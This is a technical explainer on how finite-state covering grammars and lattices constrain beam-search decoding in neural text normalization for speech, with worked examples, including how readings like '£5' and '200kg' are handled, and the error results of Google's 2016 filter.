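# Finite-state grammars as constraints on neural text generation

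## Text normalization, finite-state machines and beam search

A finite-state grammar is a set of rules, simple enough to draw as a network of points and arrows, that can specify exactly which strings of text are acceptable. Engineers use these grammars to constrain neural text generators, which build text piece by piece from learned probabilities. The grammar lists the acceptable outputs for each case, and the generator chooses among them. Google researchers tried this in 2016 on one component of text-to-speech systems. Developers now apply the same kind of grammar to large language models that must produce a strict format, such as a request from one program to another. Koo, Liu and He (2024) point out in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* that tuning a model makes format errors rarer but does not guarantee that they won't occur.

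The speech application is easier to start with, because anyone can hear the error when a voice reads the wrong currency.

### Reading written text aloud

Text normalization converts written text into the words a reader would say. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, give the example "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall and weighs 150lb". A person reading this aloud says "six feet" for "6ft" and "one hundred fifty pounds" for "150lb", and reads the other seven words as written. A text-to-speech system has to make the same conversions before it can work out any pronunciation.

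Both expressions in the giraffe sentence are measures. Measures are one semiotic class, meaning a type of expression that people write differently from how they say it. Other classes include dates, times, sums of money, telephone numbers and fractions, each with its own conventions. New classes keep appearing. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) mentions "S01/E02" (season one, episode two) and the rating "4.5/5", which people read as "four point five out of five".

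The written form alone often does not determine how text is read aloud. "123" is read "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave". "4/5" may be a date, a fraction or a rating. In Russian, even a plain number like 323 has several spoken forms because number words change with grammatical case.

After splitting the text into tokens (words, punctuation marks, or whole expressions such as a date), a system must therefore determine which readings are possible for each token and pick the one that fits the sentence. The first step needs no context, and a fairly small set of rules can cover it. For example, "123" is never read as "one hundred thirty two" in any sentence. Picking the right reading does need context, and a trained network is better at that. The methods described below for combining grammars and networks depend on this division of work.

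For decades engineers wrote the rules for both jobs by hand. The earliest text-to-speech systems had these rules directly in their Fortran or C code, and Bell Labs later moved them into finite-state transducers. Google's system, Kestrel, takes the same approach. One set of grammars divides the text into tokens, assigns each a semiotic class and breaks it into parts, so that "$30" becomes a record of class money with the currency US dollars and the amount 30. Kestrel then moves the currency behind the amount, because English speakers say it last, and a second set of grammars turns the record into "thirty dollars". Kestrel also has some statistical components, for instance to choose Russian word endings, but most of its rules are hand-written. Such grammars take linguistic expertise to write and get hard to maintain as they grow, which is the main reason to train a network on examples instead.

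Text normalization has few naturally occurring examples to learn from. Translators produce parallel texts because people want to read them, but people have little reason to write down that "6ft" means "six feet", since English speakers already know it. Sproat and Jaitly therefore ran Kestrel over Wikipedia, which gave them 1.1 billion words of English and 290 million words of Russian with a spoken form for every token. Google released the data and used both languages in a public Kaggle competition in late 2017. The release page, *text normalization data*, now also offers Polish.

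Sproat and Jaitly manually checked about 1,000 examples and estimated that 0.1% of Kestrel's English labels and 2.1% of its Russian labels were wrong. The most common Russian mistake was to write years as cardinal numbers ("two thousand twelve") where Russian requires ordinals ("two thousand twelfth"). Zhang and colleagues found that Kestrel's error rate was about 0.67% on a later English test set that human annotators had corrected. Every sentence in that set contained at least one expression that needed normalization, so the set was probably harder than average text. A network trained on the Wikipedia data learns to imitate Kestrel, and its score on that data measures agreement with Kestrel, even where Kestrel is wrong.

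### The 2016 network and its errors

Sproat and Jaitly tried two designs. In the first, one network proposed readings for each token, and a separate language model (a network trained to predict the next word) chose among them. The second used a single network for the whole task and mostly performed better, so later work built on it.

This second network is a recurrent network with attention. It processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its encoder reads the input and stores a vector for each position, and its decoder produces the output. Before each output word, the attention mechanism computes a weighted average of the stored vectors, with most of the weight on the positions that matter for that word.

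The network takes characters as input, because the individual digits of "123" determine how to say it, and outputs words. To keep the input short, it gets one token at a time with three words on either side, and tags mark the token to normalize. For "I live at 123 King Ave", with the tags around "123", the correct output is "one twenty three". For an ordinary word, the correct output is a special label meaning "leave this alone", and for most punctuation it is silence. Early versions produced the "leave this alone" label far too often, so Sproat and Jaitly kept only about one in ten of the examples with that label in training. The English network trained for five and a half days on eight graphics processors.

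With no grammar to help it, the network matched Kestrel on 99.7% of English test tokens and 99.3% of Russian ones. That sounds close to finished. The make-up of the English test text suggests otherwise:

| Type of token | Number | Share of all tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 68,029 | 73.6% | 99.8% |
| Punctuation | 17,726 | 19.2% | 100.0% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 3.0% | 99.9% |
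| Cardinal numbers | 1,067 | 1.2% | 98.9% |
| Measures | 142 | 0.15% | 98.6% |
| Money | 36 | 0.04% | 97.2% |
| Times | 8 | 0.01% | 75.0% |
| All tokens, including types not listed | 92,416 | 100% | 99.7% |

Ordinary words and punctuation make up almost 93% of the tokens, and the correct output for nearly all of them is the word itself or silence. Even if the network had misread every measure and sum of money in the test, its overall accuracy would have dropped by less than 0.2 percentage points. The scores for the rare classes are limited by how few cases they rest on. The 97.2% accuracy on money, for example, reflects one error in 36 cases.

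Zhang and colleagues later trained a network of the same design on about 10 million English tokens. It got 99.79% of all tokens right, but only 98.20% of those in the interesting semiotic classes. It got 97.99% of sentences right, so about one sentence in fifty contained an error. Sentence accuracy is the more useful measure for a voice that reads whole articles aloud.

These percentages don't show how strange the errors are. Sproat and Jaitly's network turned "2 mA" (two milliamperes) into "two million liters" and the time "18:00:00Z" into "eighteen hundred cubic minutes", and it moved a date from November to October. In Russian, "16 GB" became "sixteen hertz" and "750 volts" became "seven hundred fifty hectares". The best-known example, "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros", comes from the first of the two designs. The second design's only clear wrong-unit error in the English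 test was "two million liters", but nobody can predict where the next one will occur.

Many other errors do little harm. Zhang and colleagues compare two misreadings of "the road is 45 km long". A listener who hears "forty five kilometer" still learns the length of the road despite the bad grammar, whereas "thirty five kilometers" gives the wrong length with no sign of a mistake. They call the second kind an unrecoverable error, because the output is fluent but has the wrong meaning, and the listener cannot work out the original. Sproat and Jaitly call such errors "silly". "One grams" for "1 g" is harmless, as is a Russian number with the wrong case ending, and most of the first design's number errors in Russian were of that sort.

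An error count that combines the two kinds can rank systems in the wrong order. On the hand-corrected English data, a 2019 network from Zhang and colleagues, which already had some help from a grammar, made real errors on 0.28% of tokens, well under half of Kestrel's rate. But the network also read the Roman numeral "II" as "the third" and, in one of a few rare cases, "but" as "Sunday". Kestrel never makes errors like these. Its typical mistakes are closer to leaving "ed" unexpanded in "3rd ed", which a listener can usually work out.

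Sproat and Jaitly suggest that a network may swap volts for hectares because recurrent networks are good at grouping words that occur in similar contexts. Units of measurement all follow numbers, so the network learns to group them and sometimes produces one in place of another. This grouping is useful for many language tasks, but it causes errors in text normalization, which requires the exact unit in the written text.

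Zhang and colleagues say that the causes are not fully understood, but they suggest two possible ones. The first is a lack of training data. A network may handle "3kg" and still fail on "3mA", which is much rarer. The second is that the network may give more weight to context than to the input itself. In their example, a network might read the year in "April 12, 908" as "nineteen o eight", since perhaps 99% of the dates in Wikipedia that follow this pattern have a four-digit year.

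The network did more than memorize its training data, but it was much less dependable on unfamiliar tokens. About 99.5% of the English test tokens also occur in the training text, so Sproat and Jaitly looked separately at those that do not. The network got 90.6% of these right, compared with 99.8% of the familiar ones. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, can make similar errors. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same task expanded "Cherokee's 2.8 V 6" (an engine) to "two point eight volts six".

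A second network that checks the output for fluency does not help much either, because these errors are fluent. In Sproat and Jaitly's first design, the proposals included the correct reading for 99.8% of English tokens, but the final choice was correct for only 99.3%. So in about five of every seven errors, the correct reading was available and the language model chose another. If the proposals include both "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms", a language model has little basis for choosing between them, since both are good English.

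These figures all describe networks from the 2010s and are out of date for at least one part of the problem. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, found that Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model released in May 2026, had practically solved the reading of numbers. The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable errors is less dated than the scores.

### A finite-state machine for "2kg"

A constraint needs a compact way to specify exactly which readings are allowed. The simplest device for this is a finite-state acceptor, which consists of a set of labels, a finite set of states, one start state, a set of final states, and a set of arrows, each of which leads from one state to another and carries a label. The acceptor accepts a string if the labels along some path from the start state to a final state spell that string. An arrow may also carry the empty label, usually written ε, which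 adds nothing to the string.

A finite-state transducer is a finite-state automaton with two labels on every arrow, one for input and one for output. Each path through it pairs an input string with an output string, such as a written form with a spoken form. Mohri, Pereira and Riley (2011) stress in *Speech Recognition with Weighted Finite-State Transducers* that a transducer describes a relation between strings, which need not be a function, since one input may have several outputs. This suits text normalization, because a token can have several reasonable readings.

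The toy transducer below covers the inputs 2kg, 3kg, 2mg and 3mg. State 0 is the start state and state 3 is the only final state. The costs, explained shortly, are invented.

| Arrow | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 2 | two | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 3 | three | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | k | ε | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | g | kilograms | 0.22 |
| 2 → 3 | g | kilogram | 1.61 |
| 1 → 4 | m | ε | 0 |
| 4 → 3 | g | milligrams | 0 |

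The grammar makes no attempt to decide between "kilograms" and "kilogram". It lists both and mildly prefers the plural.

To find the readings of one particular input, we write that input as an acceptor, a chain of states A, B, C and D with arrows labelled 2, k and g. We then compose the two machines, so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second. For this purpose, an acceptor counts as a transducer whose input and output labels are the same. Each state of the combined machine pairs one state from each original, and an arrow remains only if its label has a match in the other machine.

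The combined machine starts in the pair (A, 0). The chain's first symbol, 2, matches an arrow in the grammar, which gives an arrow to (B, 1) with the output "two". The grammar's arrow for 3 has no match and is dropped. From (B, 1), the chain's next symbol is k, so the arrow for k stays and leads to (C, 2), while the arrow for m is dropped. The last symbol, g, matches two arrows, and both lead to (D, 3), which is a final state because D and 3 are both final. Two complete paths remain, one for "two kilograms" and one for "two kilogram". If the input were "giraffe", there would be no complete path.

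The last step is projection, which keeps one side of a transducer and discards the other. Projecting the combined machine onto its output leaves an acceptor for exactly two strings, "two kilograms" and "two kilogram". An acceptor that holds all the readings a grammar allows for one input is called a lattice. This one excludes "two milligrams" and "two million liters". With only two readings, the lattice hardly saves any space over a plain list. It saves more when an expression has several parts with a few options each, because the paths share arrows.

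Computing with costs requires one operation to combine them along a path and another to compare different paths. Two such operations that obey certain algebraic laws form a semiring. The relevant one here is the tropical semiring, which adds costs along each path and takes the lowest total among competing paths. For example, if two paths spell the same string, one with arrow costs of 1 and 3 and the other with arrow costs of 2 and 3, their totals are 4 and 5, so the string's cost is 4.

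Final states can also have a cost, called the exit cost, which is added to the total for any path that ends there. In the toy machine the exit cost of state 3 is zero, so "two kilograms" costs 0 + 0 + 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 and "two kilogram" costs 1.61. A step with zero cost leaves the total unchanged, and a step with infinite cost is impossible. A negative cost works as a reward. For example, an exit cost of −1 at state 3 would lower the total cost of every complete reading by 1.

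The weights 0.22 and 1.61 are the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the negative logarithm gives likely events small weights and unlikely events large ones. It also turns multiplication into addition, so the path whose probabilities have the largest product becomes the path whose weights have the smallest sum. This is why Mohri, Pereira and Riley (2002), in *Weighted Finite-State Transducers in Speech Recognition*, call the tropical semiring the right choice for negative log probabilities when only the best path matters. No probability exceeds 1, so a negative weight can't come from a probability and is instead a reward that the grammar writer adds by hand.

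### Beam search

A neural decoder also uses probabilities. Given the input and the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary as the next word, and to a special mark that ends the output. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities at each step. These products can be too small for computers to represent accurately, so programs add logarithms instead, as with the costs in the previous section.

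Finding the best-scoring output is hard because there are too many candidates to score them all. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step, but it can miss the best output because a good first word may have only mediocre continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

In this example, the input is "2kg", the beam has a width of 2, and the network is much less certain than a real one would be. For the first word, it gives "twenty" a probability of 0.5, "two" 0.4 and "ten" 0.1. The negative log probabilities are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30. The beam keeps the two words with the lowest values, "twenty" and "two", and drops "ten".

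At the second step the search extends both survivors. Suppose that after "twenty" the network gives "kilograms" 0.6 and "kilometers" 0.4, and that after "two" it gives "kilograms" 0.8 and "kilogram" 0.2. The candidates are then:

| Partial output | Probability | Cost | In the beam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| two kilograms | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14 | yes |
| twenty kilograms | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20 | yes |
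| twenty kilometers | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61 | no |
| two kilogram | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.92 + 1.61 = 2.53 | no |

Greedy search would have chosen "twenty" at the first step and produced "twenty kilograms". Beam search also kept "two" as a candidate, and "two kilograms" scored higher after the next step. The procedure is the same with a realistic vocabulary. With 1,000 words and a beam of 2, the search considers 2,000 candidates at each step and keeps two.

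Beam search cannot recover what it discards, so if it drops the right first word, no later evidence can bring that word back. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reports that small beams often miss the output to which the network assigns the highest probability. Wider beams miss it less often but are biased toward short outputs. Each extra word lowers an output's probability, so short outputs tend to score higher, and *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that a wider beam is better at finding them.

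A wider beam also doesn't help when the network's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the network in the example had given "two" a probability of 0.2 and "ten" 0.3. Then "two" would have dropped out at the first step. A beam of 3 would have kept it, but "two kilograms" would have reached a probability of 0.16, and "twenty kilograms" would still have ranked first. But the lattice for "2kg" contains no reading that begins with "twenty". Since the lattice and the network both assign costs, a decoder can add them together, as Google's 2016 filter does.

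## How Google's 2016 filter steers a neural decoder

Sproat and Jaitly added a grammar to the network that handles the whole task by itself. They applied the grammar only during beam search, without retraining the network. They describe this as more or less the opposite of earlier work, in which a transducer generated candidate outputs and a network helped to score them.

The filter depends on the network normalizing one token at a time. While the decoder builds an output for "2kg", the filter can look up the readings of "2kg" and rule out everything else. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that rewrites whole sentences at once is much harder to correct this way, because it is hard to tell which output words came from which token.

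### A short grammar for measures and money

The grammar covers only measures and sums of money, two classes in which the network is prone to silly errors. Sproat and Jaitly wrote it in Thrax, a language for finite-state grammars whose compiler turns rules into transducers. Two invented rules show the style:

```
unit = "kg" : ("kilogram" | "kilograms");
measure = number ("" : " ") unit;
```

A colon separates input from output, a vertical bar means "or", and pieces written side by side apply in order. The second rule reads a number, inserts a space and then reads the unit. If `number` turns "2" into "two", the rule turns "2kg" into "two kilogram" or "two kilograms".

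The real grammar has about 150 lines. Its lists of about 450 English money and measure terms give the possible words for each abbreviation. The number words come from a separate transducer. Sproat and Jaitly built it from a few hundred number names with an algorithm that Gorman and Sproat introduced in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016).

About half of the 150 lines only move currency signs behind the amount, so that "£5" becomes "5£". This is awkward for a finite-state machine, whose only memory is its current state. To output the right currency after reading "£" and then the whole number, it needs a separate copy of the number states for each currency. This is possible because the list of currencies is finite. The rules for moving the signs are mechanical and do not depend on the language.

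Google's full English rules were far longer than the filter's grammar, at 9,840 lines of Thrax, and the Russian rules ran to 13,278, according to *Induction of Finite-State Covering Grammars for Text Normalization* (Sproat, 2018). Part of the difference is that those rules cover many more classes than the filter does. Their task is also harder, because they must produce the one reading that fits the context, while the filter's grammar only has to include that reading among its outputs.

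Sproat and Jaitly therefore let the grammar overgenerate on purpose. For "24.2kg" it gives both "twenty four point two kilogram" and "twenty four point two kilograms". The singular is right in "a 24.2kg parcel" and the plural in "it weighs 24.2kg". The network chooses between them based on the neighbouring words. This kind of grammar, which Google's researchers call a covering grammar, lists all reasonable readings of an input without choosing among them.

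*Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization* (Wu, Gorman and Sproat, 2016) took overgeneration further, with a covering grammar of about 700 lines that is meant to work for any language. To adapt it to a particular language, a native speaker supplies a small word list (75 entries for English, 220 for Russian), and number names come from the same learning algorithm as in the filter. Speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean say the equivalent of "PM" before the time, so the grammar offers both "three thirty PM" and "PM three thirty" in every language. A trained ranking model then picks one.

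The extra options made the results worse, because each needless reading gave the ranker another chance to choose wrongly. With a hand-built English grammar and a ranker that looked at neighbouring words, Wu and colleagues measured an error rate of 7.5% on the words that came from normalization. With the permissive grammar and the same kind of ranker, the rate was 10.1%. In Russian it rose from 14.9% to 17.7%. The filter's English-specific word lists keep out odd readings like "PM three thirty", but a careless entry in those lists would add needless readings too.

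### From a token to a lattice

Before the network normalizes a token, the decoder composes the grammar with that token. For most tokens, such as "giraffe", the composition fails and the decoder ignores the grammar. This lets a grammar for two classes work alongside a network that handles every class, but the filter doesn't protect measures that are missing from the grammar.

If the composition succeeds, the decoder projects the result onto its output side to get a lattice of readings. The lattice's compactness matters most in languages like Russian. Wu and colleagues found that an English token almost never had more than 100 candidates in their system, but their Russian number grammar allowed every inflected form of every word and produced far too many to handle. If each of three words has six forms, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible strings, but a lattice can hold them all with 18 arrows.

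Once the grammar matches a token, the network can choose only among the lattice's readings, which do not include the label "leave this alone". This can go wrong if the right reading is missing. For example, if the grammar listed only "meter" and "meters" for "m", a headline that used "2m" for "two million" would come out as "two meters", even if the sentence was plainly about people. Sproat and Jaitly knew that the grammar might match tokens it should not, so they also reported the scores for all the other classes. Wu and colleagues' system is more conservative on this point because its ranker can always leave the token unchanged.

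### Scoring unfinished outputs

The lattice for "£5" has three states. An arrow labelled "five" leads from state 0 to state 1, and two arrows, labelled "pound" and "pounds", lead from state 1 to state 2, the only final state.

This lattice accepts only complete readings, but beam search has to score incomplete outputs. After the first step, each candidate is a single word. The lattice rejects "five" just as it rejects "banana", because neither word alone reaches a final state. If the decoder gave an infinite cost to everything the lattice rejects, it would lose every candidate at the first step.

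Sproat and Jaitly solve this with prefix closure, which makes the lattice also accept every beginning of an allowed string. The program makes every non-final state final by changing its final weight from infinity to 0. The lattice now accepts "five" and still rejects "banana".

Prefix closure is safe only if the lattice has no dead ends, which are states from which no path leads to a final state. In the earlier toy grammar for kilograms and milligrams, the input "2m" matches the arrows for 2 and then m, but ends before the path reaches a final state. If the program made the states on this path final, the lattice would accept "two" as the beginning of a reading that does not exist. Finite-state software therefore usually removes dead ends. For "2m" this would leave nothing, so the match would fail and the network would run without the filter.

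With the closed lattice, the decoder can work out which words may come next. Take the input "200kg", with a lattice that allows "two hundred kilogram" and "two hundred kilograms", and suppose the output so far is "two hundred". The decoder then proceeds as follows:

1. It turns "two hundred" into an acceptor, a chain of two arrows.
2. It attaches a second acceptor that accepts any one word. This has one arrow for each word in the output vocabulary, which Sproat's talk puts at one to two thousand words.
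3. It composes the result with the lattice. Only "kilogram" and "kilograms" have matching arrows there.
4. It gives each matching word the exit cost of the lattice state that the word leads to, and gives every other word, such as "milligram", an infinite cost.

The exit cost is the only finite cost the lattice supplies in this procedure. The toy grammar for "2kg" slightly favored the plural, but the 2016 filter leaves that choice entirely to the network.

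Step 3 is simple because the network outputs whole words, so the grammar and the network can share one set of labels. Current language models generate tokens, which often do not match a grammar's units. Koo and colleagues, who cite Google's work as an early example of guiding a network with automata, also had to handle this mismatch.

### The reward for finishing

Because prefix closure makes the lattice accept "five", the decoder can end the output there and leave out the currency. Sproat and Jaitly's network made this error when it ran without the filter, reading "£5" as "five".

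Their answer is to reward complete readings. They give the original final states an exit cost of −1000, which they wrote into the Thrax grammar itself, though they note that the program could just as well set it while running. The exit costs for "£5" change as follows:

| State | Output so far | Original lattice | After prefix closure | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | infinite | 0 | 0 |
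| 1 | five | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | five pound, five pounds | 0 | 0 | −1000 |

In an example with invented numbers, the network gives "five" a probability of 0.98 as the first word. After "five", it gives 0.70 to the stop mark that ends the output, 0.20 to "pounds", 0.06 to "euros" and 0.04 to "pound". It then gives the stop mark 0.99 after "pounds" or "euros" and 0.95 after "pound". The table shows the total cost of each finished output. In each column, the search picks the output with the lowest cost.

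| Output | Network alone | With the lattice but no reward | With the lattice and the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | **0.38** | **0.38** | 0.38 |
| five pounds | 1.64 | 1.64 | **−998.36** |
| five euros | 2.84 | infinite | infinite |
| five pound | 3.29 | 3.29 | −996.71 |

Without the reward, the lattice excludes "five euros", which was not the top candidate, and "five" still ranks first. With the reward, "five pounds" ranks first by a wide margin. "Five pounds" and "five pound" get the same reward, so they stay 1.65 apart in every column, and the network's scores still determine the choice between singular and plural.

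In this example, any reward above 1.26 would have been enough. A reward of 1,000 is far larger than the costs a network normally produces. A word with a probability of one in a million has a cost of 13.8, so the reward could offset 72 such words in a row. In practice, any complete reading ranks above any incomplete one, as long as both are still in the beam. An infinite reward would be worse, because all complete readings would tie at minus infinity and the network's scores would no longer rank "pounds" above "pound".

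A much smaller reward would let a confident network overrule the grammar, but this would rarely help when the grammar is wrong, because the lattice would still allow only its own readings and their beginnings. In the "2m" example, the network could avoid "two meters" only by stopping at "two", and it still could not output "two million".

### When the right reading drops out of the beam

The grammar rewards a reading only at its last word. Until then, the decoder ranks readings by the network's probabilities. Suppose that for "200kg" the network correctly begins with "two", then gives the stop mark a probability of 0.9 and "hundred" only 0.1. The grammar rewards neither option, since "two" and "two hundred" are both incomplete readings. With a beam width of 1, the search ends at "two" and never reaches the reward. With a beam width of 2, it also keeps "two hundred". If the search continues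 after finding its first finished output, "two hundred kilograms" gets the reward at the next step and wins. Sproat and Jaitly write that the network can in principle still stop at "two hundred", but that the reward nearly always prevents such outputs.

Sproat and Jaitly also report three cases with Indian rupees in which the grammar matched the token but the output was still wrong. For example, "Rs.149" came out as "six". They think the network probably produced no path that included the right answer. They say the only solution for such errors is probably to override the network case by case.

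That explanation is hard to reconcile with the procedure the paper describes. If the decoder checks every word in the vocabulary against the lattice, "six" should have an infinite cost as the first word for "Rs.149", while "one" should have a finite cost, however low a probability the network assigns it. The program may have shortlisted the network's most probable words before checking them against the lattice. If "one" was not on the shortlist, every word on it would have had an infinite cost, leaving the program no good option. An error in the grammar could also have caused the problem, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

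Pruning does less damage if the decoder first uses the lattice to remove disallowed continuations. Every partial output in the beam is then the beginning of an allowed reading. The search may still miss the best reading or stop too early, but it cannot turn "Rs.149" into "six".

Machine translation has a harder version of this problem. *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints* (2018) describes a decoder that must include certain terms in a translation but is otherwise free. A partial translation that contains a required term may score worse than one without it and drop out of an ordinary beam. A very wide beam might keep it, but searching that many candidates is impractical. The decoder therefore keeps candidates in separate groups according to which required terms they contain, using the states of an acceptor to track those terms.

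The same idea would help with "200kg". If "two hundred" competed only with other outputs at the same lattice state, it would stay in the search even with a very low probability. The decoder would score more partial outputs at each step, but lattices for single tokens are usually small.

### How the costs add up

Sproat and Jaitly write that the decoder combines the lattice's costs with the network's scores, but give no formula. The missing formula hardly matters for "£5", because each complete reading passes through only one rewarded state. It matters more when one complete reading is also the beginning of another.

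Suppose that a grammar allows both "five pounds" and "five pounds zero pence" for "£5.00". The decoder might count only the exit cost of the state that the output has reached, which is how weighted acceptors normally work. Or it might add the result of every lattice query to a running total. The table shows the grammar's contribution to the total under each method, leaving out the network's costs:

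| Output so far | Exit cost here | Latest exit cost only | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| five pounds | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| five pounds zero | 0 | 0 | −1000 |
| five pounds zero pence | −1000 | −1000 | −2000 |

With a running total, the longer reading is rewarded twice. If both readings stay in the beam, it scores about 1,000 higher than "five pounds", whatever the network's probabilities are. A speech system that used this method would tend to read out the zero pence even where no person would say it.

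If only the latest exit cost counts, the two complete readings get the same reward, and the network's scores decide between them. But the longer reading has to pass through "five pounds zero", which gets no reward and scores about 1,000 lower than "five pounds". A narrow beam may drop the longer reading there, and with a beam width of 1 the shorter reading would always win.

The paper also does not explain how the decoder treats the stop mark. The lattice has no arrow for this mark, so a decoder that handled it like any other word could never end the output, even after "five pounds". The decoder must therefore have treated it separately, perhaps by letting the output end at any state that the closed lattice accepts, as the "£5" example assumes.

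The 2016 description also doesn't make clear when the costs are added. The "£5" example adds them to finished log probabilities. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the original system applied the constraint before converting the network's raw scores into probabilities, which can distort the ranking of the allowed readings.

### Forbidding the stop mark instead

The decoder doesn't need the reward if it never ends an output before a complete reading. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 system, the decoder ensures this by moving through the lattice and the network's output in parallel. At each step, it can choose only words on the arrows that leave the current lattice state, and it can choose the stop mark only at a final state.

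This also removes the need for prefix closure. The decoder follows "five" to state 1 and reads the labels on the arrows leaving it, "pound" and "pounds", so it does not have to test whether the lattice accepts "five" as a string. Unlike the 2016 procedure, it also does not have to retrace the whole output at every step.

With the same invented probabilities for "£5", ending the output after "five" now has an infinite cost. The decoder chooses "five pounds", with a cost of 1.64, over "five pound", with a cost of 3.29. For "200kg", the decoder cannot stop after "two", so it continues to "two hundred" even with a beam width of 1. For "£5.00", the grammar allows both the stop mark and "zero" after "five pounds" and gives neither a bonus, so the choice depends on the network's probabilities.

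A failure like "Rs.149" could still occur if the program shortlisted words before it applied the lattice. The lattice would then require the output to begin with "one", but the shortlist would not contain "one".

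## What the 2016 filter fixed, missed and seemed to worsen

Sproat and Jaitly tested the filter on three sets of English text and one of Russian. For each set, they ran a network with and without the filter and counted how often its output matched Kestrel's label.

For these tests, Sproat and Jaitly retrained the networks on 11.4 million tokens of English and 11.9 million of Russian, much less data than they used for the network trained on most of the billion-word Wikipedia collection. They chose an amount that people could label by hand, because a team building a system for a new language has no Kestrel to label its text. One of the two researchers labelled 1,000 tokens in about seven minutes. At that speed, one person could label ten million tokens in about 29 forty-hour weeks, which is feasible for a small team.

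The standard English test text contains few measures and even fewer sums of money, so the second test uses 1,000 sentences that each contain a measure or a sum of money. Some of these expressions also occur in the training data, so the third test uses only expressions that do not. The fourth test does the same for Russian.

| Test | Class | Number | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
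|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Measures | 142 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Standard English | Money | 36 | 97.2% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| English rich in both | Measures | 979 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 21 | 9 |
| English rich in both | Money | 312 | 96.5% | 97.1% | 11 | 9 |
| Unseen English | Measures | 863 | 96.1% | 97.9% | 34 | 18 |
| Unseen English | Money | 471 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 21 | 21 |
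| Unseen Russian | Measures | 1,131 | 87.7% | 85.6% | 139 | 163 |
| Unseen Russian | Money | 155 | 83.2% | 79.6% | 26 | 32 |

The percentages come from the paper, and the error counts are calculated from them. In the runs without the filter, the program dropped a few tokens because of how it buffered data, so the filtered runs include two more unseen English measures, two more Russian measures and two more Russian sums of money than the table lists.

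### Gains in English

Across the three English tests, the filter cut errors on measures from 59 to 28, but errors on money only from 33 to 30. Some of the errors it fixed were serious. Without the filter, the network read "11 billion AED", a sum in United Arab Emirates dirhams, as "eleven billion danish", and "33 rpm" as "thirty two revolutions per minute". It also read the "2 mA" from the earlier experiment as two megaamperes, a billion times too much. With the filter, it read all three correctly.

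The filter helped more with unseen measures (1.8 percentage points) than in the second test (1.2 points), where some of the measures were familiar. This fits the idea that a lack of examples causes some of the network's errors. With the filter, the network got 97.9% of the unseen measures right, the same share it got right in the second test without the filter.

On the standard test, the scores for all the other classes stayed the same. Sproat and Jaitly describe the other classes as unaffected on the second test too, but accuracy on ordinary words fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. Because the scores are rounded, the drop could be between 1 and 22 of the 11,224 ordinary words.

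The standard test is too small to show much by itself. It has 36 sums of money, and the score on them rose from 97.2% to 100% because of a single one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are far too narrow on small test sets. At the extreme, the usual formula gives a perfect score an error bar of zero. A better rule of thumb is that after n cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3/36, or one sum in twelve.

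To compare the two versions, we only need the tokens that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the filter made no difference on average, each of these tokens would be like a coin toss. On the standard test, the filter removed four errors in total. If it added none, that is like four tosses all coming up the same way, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so it could easily be luck. In the second test, the filter removed 12 errors on measures, and twelve tosses all come up the same way only about once in 2,000 tries.

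There is good evidence that the filter helps with English measures, but hardly any that it helps with amounts of money. Zhang and colleagues later had the same difficulty with the standard test, where a newer grammar brought no statistically significant gain for any single class. On a test set of about a million tokens, the gains were significant for several classes.

Accuracy also varies between networks without the filter. The paper gives two sets of scores for an unfiltered English network trained on the smaller dataset. In one, the network makes six errors on the 142 measures and gets 97.4% of dates right, and in the other it makes four errors and gets 99.7% right. Sproat and Jaitly don't explain the difference, but the second network may have trained for longer. The network trained on the full data, about 90 times as much text, made only two errors on the measures without a filter. Sproat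 and Jaitly don't report what the filter would do for that network.

### What the filter missed in English

On the second test, nine errors on measures remained. In seven of these cases, the grammar did not match the input, so the network ran without the filter:

| Input | Why the grammar did not match |
|---|---|
| 1/2 cc | a fraction as the amount |
| 30' and 80' | an apostrophe for "feet" |
| 7000 hg | hectograms, a rare unit |
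| 600 billion kWh | a number partly in words |
| per km and /m² | no number at all |

Without the filter, the network can still make serious errors on such inputs. When trained on the full data, it read "1/2 cc" as "one minute c c".

Most of these gaps are easy to close once somebody notices them. Hectograms need one more entry in the word list, and "billion" needs one more option in the rule for numbers. But it is hard to anticipate every gap, and an addition can cause new errors. For example, 30' can also mean thirty minutes of arc, so the grammar would have to offer both readings, and the network might choose the wrong one.

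In the other two cases, the grammar was too loose. For instance, the network still read "1 g" as "one grams", because the grammar allows both the singular and the plural. A stricter grammar could safely rule out this harmless error, since "one grams" is never correct English.

The filter did not reduce the number of errors on unseen sums of money. The grammar again did not match in most of the 21 cases. The exceptions were the three rupee cases like "Rs.149", which came out as "six" although the lattice should have excluded that word.

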